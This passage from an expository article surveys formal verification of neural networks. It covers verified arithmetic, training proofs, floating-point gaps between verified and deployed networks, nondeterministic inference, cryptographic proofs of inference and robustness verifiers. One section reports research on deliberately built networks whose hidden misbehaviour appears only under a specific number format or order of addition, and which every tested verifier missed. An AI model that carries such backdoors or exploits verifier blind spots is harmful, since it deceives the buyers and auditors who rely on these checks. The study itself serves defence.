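Unless both weights are zero, changing each input by at most 1 changes the score by at most 1. ReLU never makes a difference larger, so a designer can stack many such layers without raising the limit. On a real machine, each layer adds a small rounding error, which the designer can also bound. These bounds rule out sudden jumps in the score. But the two cars, which now have scores of 10/3 and −10/3, make the same decisions as before.

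A better design can exclude the reversed car altogether. Let training adjust two numbers a and b, and define

score = a² · speed − b² · distance.

Squares can't be negative, so a higher speed or a nearer obstacle can never release the brake. No training data can produce the weights −2 and 1. This safety property holds before training. But it allows a = 0 and b = 1, and with those values the car never brakes.

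The guarantee also required an engineer who knew how braking should depend on speed and distance. That knowledge is easy to write down for a brake with two inputs but much harder for a network that receives camera images, because nobody can say whether a brighter pixel in one corner should make the car brake more or less.

These guarantees are useful and can be proved without looking at the weights, but each depends on the design of the network as well as on the arithmetic. The same verified adders and multipliers can run a network with no clamp, no limit on sensitivity and no squares.

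### Type systems that exclude classes of error

Designers can also use a type system for some of these checks. A type system is a set of rules by which a compiler labels every value with its kind and rejects programs that combine kinds wrongly. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) describes how programmers can encode a module's specification in a rich type system, so that the compiler proves the code meets it before deployment. The type system can also reject inputs the module wasn't built for.

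Haynes's compiler proposal applies this idea to AI. In the first version of the paper, Haynes names four "structural properties governing AI model correctness". The physical units must match, geometric quantities such as lengths and areas must combine by the right rules, the compiler must determine how long each value stays in memory, and the number formats must suit the values. Haynes claims that a compiler can always determine whether these properties hold, in time that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns.

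For example, the compiler stores each unit as a list of exponents for kilograms, metres and seconds, so force, in kg·m/s², becomes (1, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and the compiler allows addition or subtraction only between quantities with equal lists. Haynes's example is a training objective that contains force minus mass times acceleration. Mass is (1, 0, 0) and acceleration is (0, 1, −2), which add up to (1, 1, −2), so the compiler accepts the formula. If a programmer types velocity, (0, 1, −1), instead of acceleration, the product is (1, 1, −1) and the compiler rejects it. When some units are unknown, the compiler solves a set of linear equations for the exponents. The check also covers the slopes used in training, because a slope has the unit of the output divided by the unit of the input.

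In the braking example, w₁ must be in seconds and w₂ must have no unit, so that both products are in metres. The compiler would reject a program that passed the distance in place of the speed, a dangerous mistake that no proof about the multiplier would reveal. But it would accept −2 seconds for w₁ as well as 2 seconds, since the sign of a weight isn't part of its unit. "Correctness" in Haynes's list means that the formulas are consistent. The internal values of a language model have no physical units, so even this check can catch few errors in them.

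What the compiler catches also depends on what the programmer declares. Haynes expects it to catch a financial model that multiplies return by volatility when it should divide. But if both quantities enter the program as plain percentages, neither formula's result has a unit, and the compiler would accept both.

Haynes draws conclusions more carefully in the current version of the paper. It now proposes a compiler that carries proofs along as it translates a program into machine code, and states a theorem about when this works. The theorem requires a proved property of the source program and a proof that each translation step preserves the relevant facts, including any side conditions. Each step's output program must be the next step's input, and a final rule must connect the last statement to the machine code. If these conditions hold, the machine code has the claimed property under the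 same assumptions as the original proof. The proof of the theorem is by induction on the steps.

Haynes's main example is adding whole numbers across several computers. As with sums of 8-bit products, a limit on the number and size of the terms rules out overflow. The computers can then return their results in any order, and the answer is still the exact sum, rounded once at the end. This guarantee holds for all terms within the limit, so it doesn't depend on the weights. Proving it for the machine code would take much more than verifying an adder.

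Haynes leaves the convergence of training and the size of the remaining error, which both bear directly on behaviour, to be established separately. Haynes likewise holds that training a network to obey a physical equation encourages it to break the equation only slightly, but that guaranteeing its accuracy requires a separate bound.

Most of this is still a design. In the first version of the proposal, Haynes asks readers to take the present tense as a statement of intent, and the current version describes an evaluation that has not been done yet. On the website of Clef, the proposal's programming language, *Transparent Verification* describes a "planned verification pipeline", and *From Proofs to Silicon* uses the future tense for the step that attaches proofs to the translated program.

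### Verifying the training process

Training produces the weights, so another reply is to verify the training. At each step, a training program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It usually finds the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. Engineers can easily miss a mistake in the training code, because they tend to blame poor results on the data or the design.

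Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, gave the first machine-checked proof for a system of this kind. They wrote the system, Certigrad, in Lean. A small example from the paper shows how a proof exposes a bug. The function log(1 + eˣ) is common in neural networks, and a programmer might wrongly write its slope as 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove this, Lean reduces the claim to

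1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This equation is false for every x except 0, and its right-hand side is the correct formula. Certigrad's main theorem covers networks with random steps, where each computed gradient is only an estimate, and establishes that the estimates are right on average. The theorem applies only to models that meet certain conditions, such as the existence of the derivatives and integrals in its statement, so someone must prove those conditions for each model.

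Selsam and colleagues proved that a small model of handwritten digits met their theorem's conditions, then trained it. The loss fell as fast as with TensorFlow, Google's widely used software, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. Their theorem is about real numbers, and they acknowledge that running the system in floating point technically invalidates the specification. They also used an unverified library to multiply matrices.

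A recent book, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, extends such proofs to the layers of modern networks, including attention, a central component of language models. Its 48 main theorems establish that the formulas for backpropagation give the true derivative. For ReLU, the theorem assumes that no unit's sum is exactly zero, because the function's graph has a corner there and so has no slope. In floating point, the sum must be further from zero than the rounding error, or the computer may use the slope from the wrong side of the corner. In measurements on a network trained to read digits, rounding moved none of 29.5 million sums across zero.

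The book also bounds rounding errors in the digit network. Its theorem allows rounding to shift the network's scores by up to 5,100 in the worst case, which is far too wide a bound to guarantee which digit the network will choose. The largest measured shift was 0.000016. A more encouraging theorem shows that a training step still lowers the loss if the computed gradient is accurate enough, and the book proves this with explicit constants for a one-layer classifier. This links arithmetic to training, because smaller rounding errors make it easier to prove that a step improves the fit.

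Proofs about real-number gradients don't automatically carry over to floating point. A real-number function's values determine its slopes. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) show in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* that this can fail after rounding, because a floating-point network can produce any chosen outputs while the standard software for computing gradients returns any chosen slopes. Their result concerns slopes with respect to the inputs, which researchers use to find the parts of an image that influenced a decision, whereas training uses slopes with respect to the weights.

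But even a perfect gradient does not settle what the network learns. Suppose engineers start with the reversed weights, −2 and 1, and train the braking unit on one correct example: at a speed of 20 and a distance of 30, the sum should be 10. Let the loss be (sum − 10)². The sum is −10, so the loss is 400, and the gradient is

2 · (−20) · 20 = −800 for w₁ and 2 · (−20) · 30 = −1200 for w₂.

A step of 0.00025 times the gradient changes the weights to −1.8 and 1.3. The sum becomes 3, the loss falls to 49, and the car now brakes in this situation. But at the same speed with an obstacle 5 metres away, the sum is −36 + 6.5 = −29.5, so the car doesn't brake. Further steps bring the loss almost to zero, at weights of about −1.69 and 1.46, and the car still drives into the near obstacle. The gradient was correct at every step, but the training data contained no near obstacle.

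A second example fixes this. If the sum should also be 35 at a speed of 20 and a distance of 5, the only weights that fit both examples are 2 and −1, and training with small enough steps leads to them. If someone reverses the signs of the labels, so that the targets are −10 and −35, the same verified program leads to −2 and 1, and the theorem about the gradient still holds.

Large networks make this worse, since many sets of weights may fit the same data equally well. Selsam and colleagues list noisy data, a poor choice of model and an inadequate search for good weights among the causes of bad behaviour other than programming errors. Their proof removes none of these causes, but it makes them easier to find because engineers can rule out errors in the gradient code.

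A stronger approach would build the requirement into training. Seshia and colleagues call for training methods that use the specification and a model of the environment. They ask whether AI-based systems can be correct by construction, as some circuits are, and leave the question open.

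## Checking that the proof describes the network that is deployed

A guarantee that depends on the trained weights needs a proof about those weights. Verifiers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. A verifier usually reads the weights from a file and analyzes the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results.

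Developers of verifiers have good reasons to ignore rounding. Without it, a ReLU network consists only of weighted sums and comparisons with zero, for which mathematicians have fast methods. Modelling every rounding step exactly is possible in principle but very slow, and the network's file may not contain enough information to do it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not fix the order of arithmetic operations. The same file can therefore produce different outputs on different machines.

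### One sum, several answers

The 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can represent only even numbers. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it down to 2²⁴. The 64-bit format has enough digits to store it exactly. Therefore

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0 in 32-bit, but 1 in 64-bit.

The order of operations can also change the result, even when every operation follows IEEE 754. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0. A car that braked whenever this sum was positive would brake in either case with 64-bit arithmetic, but only in the first case with 32-bit arithmetic.

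Rounding can also destroy a property that holds for real numbers. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use because it takes less computing than the sigmoid:

SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1).

In real-number arithmetic, SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never falls as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. At the larger input, the computer rounds |x| + 1 up, which makes the result of the division too small. Each operation preserves order by itself, but the numerator and the denominator both grow with x, and a larger numerator raises the result while a larger denominator lowers it.

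### Robustness proofs that failed on the running network

These differences are tiny, but they can invalidate a verifier's results for a trained network, as Jia and Rinard (2020) first showed systematically in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their main verifier was MIPVerify, which is designed either to prove that a network is robust around an image or to produce a counterexample.

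Jia and Rinard ran the networks in PyTorch, a popular software library for AI. PyTorch offers several ways to compute a convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. They tested two of these on ordinary processors and three on graphics chips. For each one, they looked for an image around which MIPVerify had certified the network as robust, and a second image within the permitted distance that the running network labelled differently. Such a pair would show that the verifier's result did not hold for the running network.

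They found a pair in 82 of 320 cases, including at least two cases for each way of computing the convolution, counting both datasets together. One method for graphics chips is faster but makes larger rounding errors, and it failed in 32 of its 64 cases.

These figures don't show how often a robustness proof fails in ordinary use. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, so that a very small error could change the label. Most images leave more room for error. The failures also come partly from MIPVerify's solver, which itself uses floating point. CROWN, a more conservative verifier that sometimes returns no answer, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the adjusted ones. But it also gave a wrong verdict on a network that Jia and Rinard built to make it fail.

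Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety margin for rounding, for example by verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing unless someone has proved that the margin is large enough. Rounding affects some networks much more than others, and a dishonest supplier can increase the effect on purpose.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier can account for its own rounding with interval arithmetic, so that its bounds always contain the real-number result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that this doesn't guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it accepts holds for the real-number network, and practically sound if every property it accepts holds for the deployed network.

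Their definition of the deployed network includes its environment E, which covers the number format, the order of operations, the software and the hardware. The order can vary between runs, so r(x, E) is the set of all outputs the network might return for the input x. Suppose the outputs are arranged so that they stay at or above zero as long as the label is unchanged. For a set of inputs D, the two statements to prove are

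- for the real-number network f: f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D;
- for the deployed network: z ≥ 0 for every representable x in D and every z in r(x, E).

Szász and colleagues prove that, even for a plain sum of fixed numbers, a verifier can be right about the real-number value but wrong about the value the deployed system computes. For example, in the 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right is exact at every step, so a verifier that uses interval arithmetic in this order returns the range from 2 to 2, which contains the true sum. But a machine that starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones loses both of them to rounding and returns 0, which is outside that range.

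If the verifier instead follows the machine's order, it rounds outwards at each step and returns the range from 0 to 4, which contains both answers. In general, a verifier gets a lower bound that holds for every order by following the order with the smallest possible output, and an upper bound that holds for every order by following the one with the largest. If the machine always uses one known order, following that order is enough.

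Szász and colleagues prove that if the machine may add numbers in any order, some choices of order will lead the verifier to miss a possible output. Finding a safe order is hard. They show that neither sorting the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute value always gives the smallest output, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, as a closely related one is. More advanced verifiers track how values depend on one another, but for a plain sum their methods reduce to interval arithmetic, sometimes with slightly wider ranges, so they have the same weakness.

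#### Networks that behave differently on different machines

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a network trained to read MNIST digits robustly and made five altered versions. Each has a hidden behaviour that makes it misread almost every digit, but only with a particular number format or order of addition. Using the same weights and test images in both formats, one version reads 98.11% of the digits correctly in 64-bit and 0.11% in 32-bit, and another does the reverse.

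Three other versions react to the order of addition. The researchers ran them with PyTorch and with Flux, a library for the programming language Julia. The accuracy of the most easily triggered version varied as follows:

| Software and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics chip | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
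| Flux, graphics chip | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On a graphics chip, processing ten images together instead of one switched off the hidden behaviour. Another version misread the digits in only one of the eight environments, and the version with the rarest trigger read them correctly in all eight.

The researchers then gave the networks to eight leading verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have refused to certify robustness around any of these images. All ten configurations passed this test on the network in the table, and four passed it on the version that failed in one environment, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck. All ten missed both the hidden behaviour that depended on the number format and the one with the rarest trigger.

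The number-format result is the stronger evidence because the misbehaviour occurs on ordinary machines. Each configuration received the version that misbehaves in the format the verifier was not using. The rarest trigger never fired in any tested environment, so missing it is a failure only if a verifier must cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues defend that standard by arguing that nobody can easily list the orders a complex system might use.

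All five networks were built to deceive, and the experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour. The danger is greatest for a buyer who gets a network from someone else and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it. Proving that the buyer's chips round correctly would not expose the deception, because the hidden behaviour depends on correct rounding. The formats and orders give different answers only if the chip rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

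### A precision mismatch and a compiler fault at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One was in a compiler, and engineers exposed it when they fixed an older problem with numerical precision.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Separate code then picks one. On Google's TPU chips, Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32-bit to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token could be dropped before the choice was made.

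In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.3009. One operation stores this value in 32-bit precision, and another stores it in bfloat16, which rounds it to about 0.3008. If the program keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least as high as the 32-bit maximum, it discards the most probable token.

Anthropic's engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the selection code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging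 tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to two other models. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A proof about the chip's adders and multipliers would not have caught these faults, since Anthropic does not report any wrong sums or products. Neither would a proof about the real-number network, because real numbers have no formats to mix up.

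Ruling out the precision mismatch requires a proof that covers both the program and the compiler's rules. Anthropic concluded that the compiler had behaved as intended, because a default setting permits extra precision. Even a compiler proved to follow its own rules could therefore have produced the mismatch. The engineers would have had to prove that the most probable token always remains a candidate, whichever precision the compiler uses for each operation, and the attempt would have failed.

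The fault in the approximate search arose when the compiler translated the code for the TPU. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a proof about the source code could have succeeded while the TPU still returned wrong tokens. To catch this fault, someone would have had to prove that the compiler's output for the TPU behaves as the source code specifies.

In both cases the requirement can be stated in one sentence, and nobody would dispute it. That makes this kind of code a much better target for formal verification than the model's opinions or advice. Anthropic responded by switching to an exact search and using 32-bit precision for more operations. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

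### Bounds for any order, or one order for every run

Verified arithmetic helps most with closing the implementation gap. Proving what a deployed network computes requires a reliable rule, or at least an error bound, for each operation it runs, and verified arithmetic supplies these. The proof must also establish which operations run and in what order, or work for every order.

The standard error bound for sums is such an argument, because it holds for any order of addition. In the example 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, there are three additions, so with correct rounding the error is at most about

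3 · 2⁻²⁴ · (1 + 1 + 2²⁴ + 2²⁴) ≈ 6.

The answer on any such machine therefore lies between about −4 and 8. A verifier could widen the range of every sum in this way to cover all orders at once, but the ranges may become too wide to prove anything useful. Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect one to need strong assumptions about the environment.

A fixed order of addition allows much narrower ranges, but large AI services don't normally keep to one. Even when a language model always chooses the most probable token, the same question can produce different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. A common explanation for the different answers, that a graphics chip runs thousands of calculations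 in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish, is therefore mostly wrong.

The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes several requests together as a batch, and its routines split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. When the server is busy, a customer's request may share a batch with many others, so the chip adds the same numbers in a different order.

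Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion parameters and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the routines so that the order of each sum no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds, while the rewritten version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement.

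Reproducibility helps verification by reducing the set r(x, E) to a single output, though a network can still give the same wrong answer every time. A verifier that follows the same order, format and rounding can then be practically sound, but its proof applies only to that environment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics chip or version of PyTorch may still change the result. NVIDIA does not document the internal order and rounding of its tensor cores, so a verifier for them also has to rely on a reconstructed model of the chip. Jia and Rinard suggest that every sound verifier should come with a list of the implementations its results cover, and a buyer can ask for this list.

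### Removing the rounding differences

In integer arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as nothing overflows, because every sum is exact. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification because its rounding errors have known limits.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Then each product, and therefore the exact sum, is a multiple of s₀s₁. If E is a proved limit on the error of any permitted implementation, and

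s₀s₁ > 2E,

the computed sum is less than half a step away from the exact one. Rounding it to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ restores the exact sum. For example, if the inputs and weights are both multiples of 1/16, the exact sum is a multiple of 1/256, and this final step removes any error smaller than 1/512. Every implementation within the limit then produces the same result. The limit doesn't have to be tight, so a rough error bound from verified arithmetic is enough.

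The method requires a network with coarser inputs and weights, and the proof must be about that network. If engineers verify the original weights and then round them for deployment, they create a new gap between the verified network and the deployed one. Functions such as the exponential also need a fixed rule, for example a table of outputs that both the verifier and the deployed system use.

### Verifying the program code

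Another option is to verify the code that runs. A C program specifies the number format and the order of operations, and general software verifiers already check such programs for errors. To test how well this works for neural networks, Manino and colleagues assembled 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

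On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. The tool CBMC solved the most, with 371 correct verdicts, but it also reported 121 errors that did not exist. ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong verdicts. PeSCo wrongly declared programs safe ten times, which is worse than raising false alarms that waste time.

Network size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but under 10% in every category of complete networks. It solved 3% and 0% in two categories taken from a competition for network verifiers, which used networks of 64 to 512 units. Progress has been uneven. ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 295 to none between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the test collection had exposed them. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and its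 2026 version solved 114 and got none wrong.

Verified arithmetic has a direct use here. The C language leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential to each implementation, so a verifier may have to guess them. Manino and colleagues repeated the tests with explicit code for these functions from two libraries. One of them, CORE-MATH, uses algorithms that other researchers had formally verified. With explicit code, the verifiers CBMC and Pinaka gave far fewer wrong verdicts than before and almost as many correct ones. They improved most with the other library, MUSL, whose functions aren't always correctly rounded. For verification, fully defined arithmetic seems to matter more than perfect rounding. Other tools did worse with the explicit code, either because they had more to analyse or because it led them to wrong verdicts.

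Translating a network into C can also change its behaviour. Manino and colleagues had to drop two of 208 competition problems in which a network was known to violate its specification, because none of the published counterexamples for those two still worked in the C version. Even if a proof about the C code succeeds, the compiler still has to be checked. Large language models also run mostly on specialised routines for graphics chips rather than on plain C.

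### One definition for running and proving

*TorchLean* aims to prevent a gap between the network that is verified and the one that runs by using a single definition for both. An engineer writes the network inside Lean, which represents it as a graph of basic operations. The same graph can use real numbers for a mathematical proof, ranges for a robustness check, or 32-bit numbers for running the network. This removes the step of exporting the network to a separate verifier, which can lose or change details.

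Lean's proof checker cannot reason about the floating-point numbers that Lean programs normally use. TorchLean therefore defines the 32-bit format in Lean bit by bit and proves that, as long as no result overflows, each core operation returns the exact result rounded to 32 bits. Further theorems add up these rounding errors across a whole graph. This connects a theorem about real numbers to a calculation that a computer can run, which is what supporters of verified arithmetic hope for.

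That calculation is extremely slow. One stage of a test with a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's own 32-bit arithmetic, some 80,000 times as long. The networks that have been completely checked are also small. In one example, Lean certified a single-layer classifier as robust on 318 of 360 digit images.

TorchLean can call faster routines on a graphics chip, but these are not verified. Each comes with a stated assumption that its results approximately match the operation defined in Lean, under conditions that include the rounding mode and the order of addition. Engineers can test this assumption, but until someone proves it, any claim about the fast version depends on it. TorchLean states the implementation gap precisely, which is a real advance over leaving it unmentioned, but doesn't close it for the graphics chips on which large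 models run.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

The methods so far try to establish how a machine will behave for many inputs. A cryptographic proof of inference instead covers one output after the machine has produced it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement. The provider publishes the network's architecture and a commitment to its weights, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For a question x, the provider returns an answer y and a proof. The customer's software accepts if the proof shows that

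there are weights W that match the commitment, and the architecture with weights W produces y from x.

This requires an exact definition of "produces". The systems that Gong and colleagues examine use fixed-point or integer arithmetic with public rounding rules, and public tables for functions such as the exponential. If the model picks tokens at random, a committed starting value fixes the random choices. The same question and weights then always give the same answer, and the customer doesn't have to trust the provider's compiler or chips. If a faulty chip changed the answer, the provider couldn't produce a valid proof unless someone had broken the cryptography or the proof system had a bug.

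These proofs have been slow to produce. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters, though the customer could check the proof in 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of the same size, and judges such methods impractical for commercial services. But the field is moving quickly. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial services. Providers can also run their normal service and produce proofs only for the answers that an auditor selects. This works only if the normal service follows the same arithmetic rules as the proof, since otherwise the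 audited calculation may give a different answer.

A valid proof shows that the committed model gave this answer, but not that the answer is true, safe or useful. Gong and colleagues add that the proof doesn't establish how much computing the provider did, because a provider can choose weights that let a nominally large model run with as little computation as a small one.

These proofs are most powerful when combined with a proof about the weights. Suppose someone has proved, using the same fixed-point rules as the cryptographic system, that a network with weights W never recommends more than a certain dose of a medicine for any permitted input. Suppose an auditor has also confirmed that the provider's commitment is to W. Then each answer with a valid cryptographic proof stays within the limit, whatever hardware produced it. This closes the implementation gap for those answers, but only because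 someone was able to prove the limit for W.

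## Proving a property of a trained network

The simplest way to prove a property of a trained network is to run it on every possible input. Suppose the braking unit reads speed and distance as 8-bit numbers. Each has 256 possible values, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 cases, and a computer can check every decision against the specification in a fraction of a second. If engineers do this on the car's own chip, and the chip always gives the same answer to the same input, the check also covers rounding and the compiler, so it doesn't need verified arithmetic.

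The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five 8-bit inputs make 2⁴⁰ cases, about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that checks a billion a second would finish in 18 minutes. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the same machine would need more than 10⁴⁸³ years to check them all.

Even the inputs close to a single photograph are too numerous to test one by one. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to two, nearly all of them have five options, and the photograph has around 10²¹⁴⁷ versions. A verifier therefore has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

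### Bounds for a region of inputs

Local robustness can be written as a set of inequalities. A classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Suppose it picks label c for a particular input x*. The network is locally robust around x* up to a distance ε if

score(c, x) ≥ score(j, x) for every label j, whenever |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Whether an unchanged label is what people want is a separate question. With only two labels, the verifier can track the difference between the two scores and prove that it never falls below zero. Take a network that computes this difference as

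y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At x* = (0.5, 0.5), y is 0.5. For ε = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

- x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2.
- y is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

This proves robustness for every input in the region. The margin of 0.1 is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the rounding errors that correctly rounded 32-bit arithmetic can introduce in this network, so the proof also holds when the network runs in that arithmetic.

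The true minimum of y is 0.3, so the bound is loose, and it gets looser as the region grows. For ε = 0.2, the inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The first unit's output is at least 0.1 and the second's is at most 0.4, so interval arithmetic proves only that y ≥ −0.3. The true minimum is 0.1, so the network is robust, but this method can't prove it.

Interval arithmetic loses precision here because it treats the two units as unrelated. The first unit is lowest when both inputs are 0.3, while the second is highest when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.3, so no single input produces both extremes. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it accepts every true property. Interval arithmetic is sound for the real-number network but not complete.

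### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Write z for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4 when ε = 0.2. Over that range, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.4), so

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.2.

The first unit's sum is always positive, so its ReLU changes nothing. Substituting the line for the second unit gives

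y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.7.

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.3, where it equals −0.1. This method is called linear relaxation because it replaces a bent function with straight lines that enclose it. The new bound is closer to the true minimum than −0.3, but still too low to prove robustness.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU changes nothing either, and y simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is again at least 0.1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. These are the lower bounds that each method proves:

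| Method | Inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 | Inputs between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Branch and bound | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The property is false for ε = 0.3, because the input (0.8, 0.2) gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A complete verifier would find such a counterexample.

Splitting can take a lot of computation, because every ReLU unit whose sum might be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, a verifier avoids most of them. Many units have sums that can't change sign within a small region, and once linear relaxation proves a case safe, the verifier doesn't need to split it further.

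### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to show that properties of a useful network could be proved. They studied ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs such as distance and speed, and five outputs, one for each possible instruction. The properties describe sensible behaviour over large regions of inputs. For example, when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit, because a lower score makes that advice more likely. Reluplex split a unit into cases only when it had to.

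Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that the original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers decided all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

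The winner was α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN that combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics chip. It adjusts the slopes of the lines in the relaxation to get the best bound. The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Sensible advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
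| Two image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 result shows that a large number of parameters doesn't by itself make a network impossible to verify. But there were only 18 problems, ranging from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network, so a proof about a network with 138 million parameters might cover only changes to one pixel of one photograph.

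Nearly all the weights in the three traffic-sign networks are +1 or −1, and one of the networks has no other parameters. Such weights make the arithmetic simple and are easy to store, but they did not produce robust networks. No verifier proved any of the three robust, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to most of the properties.

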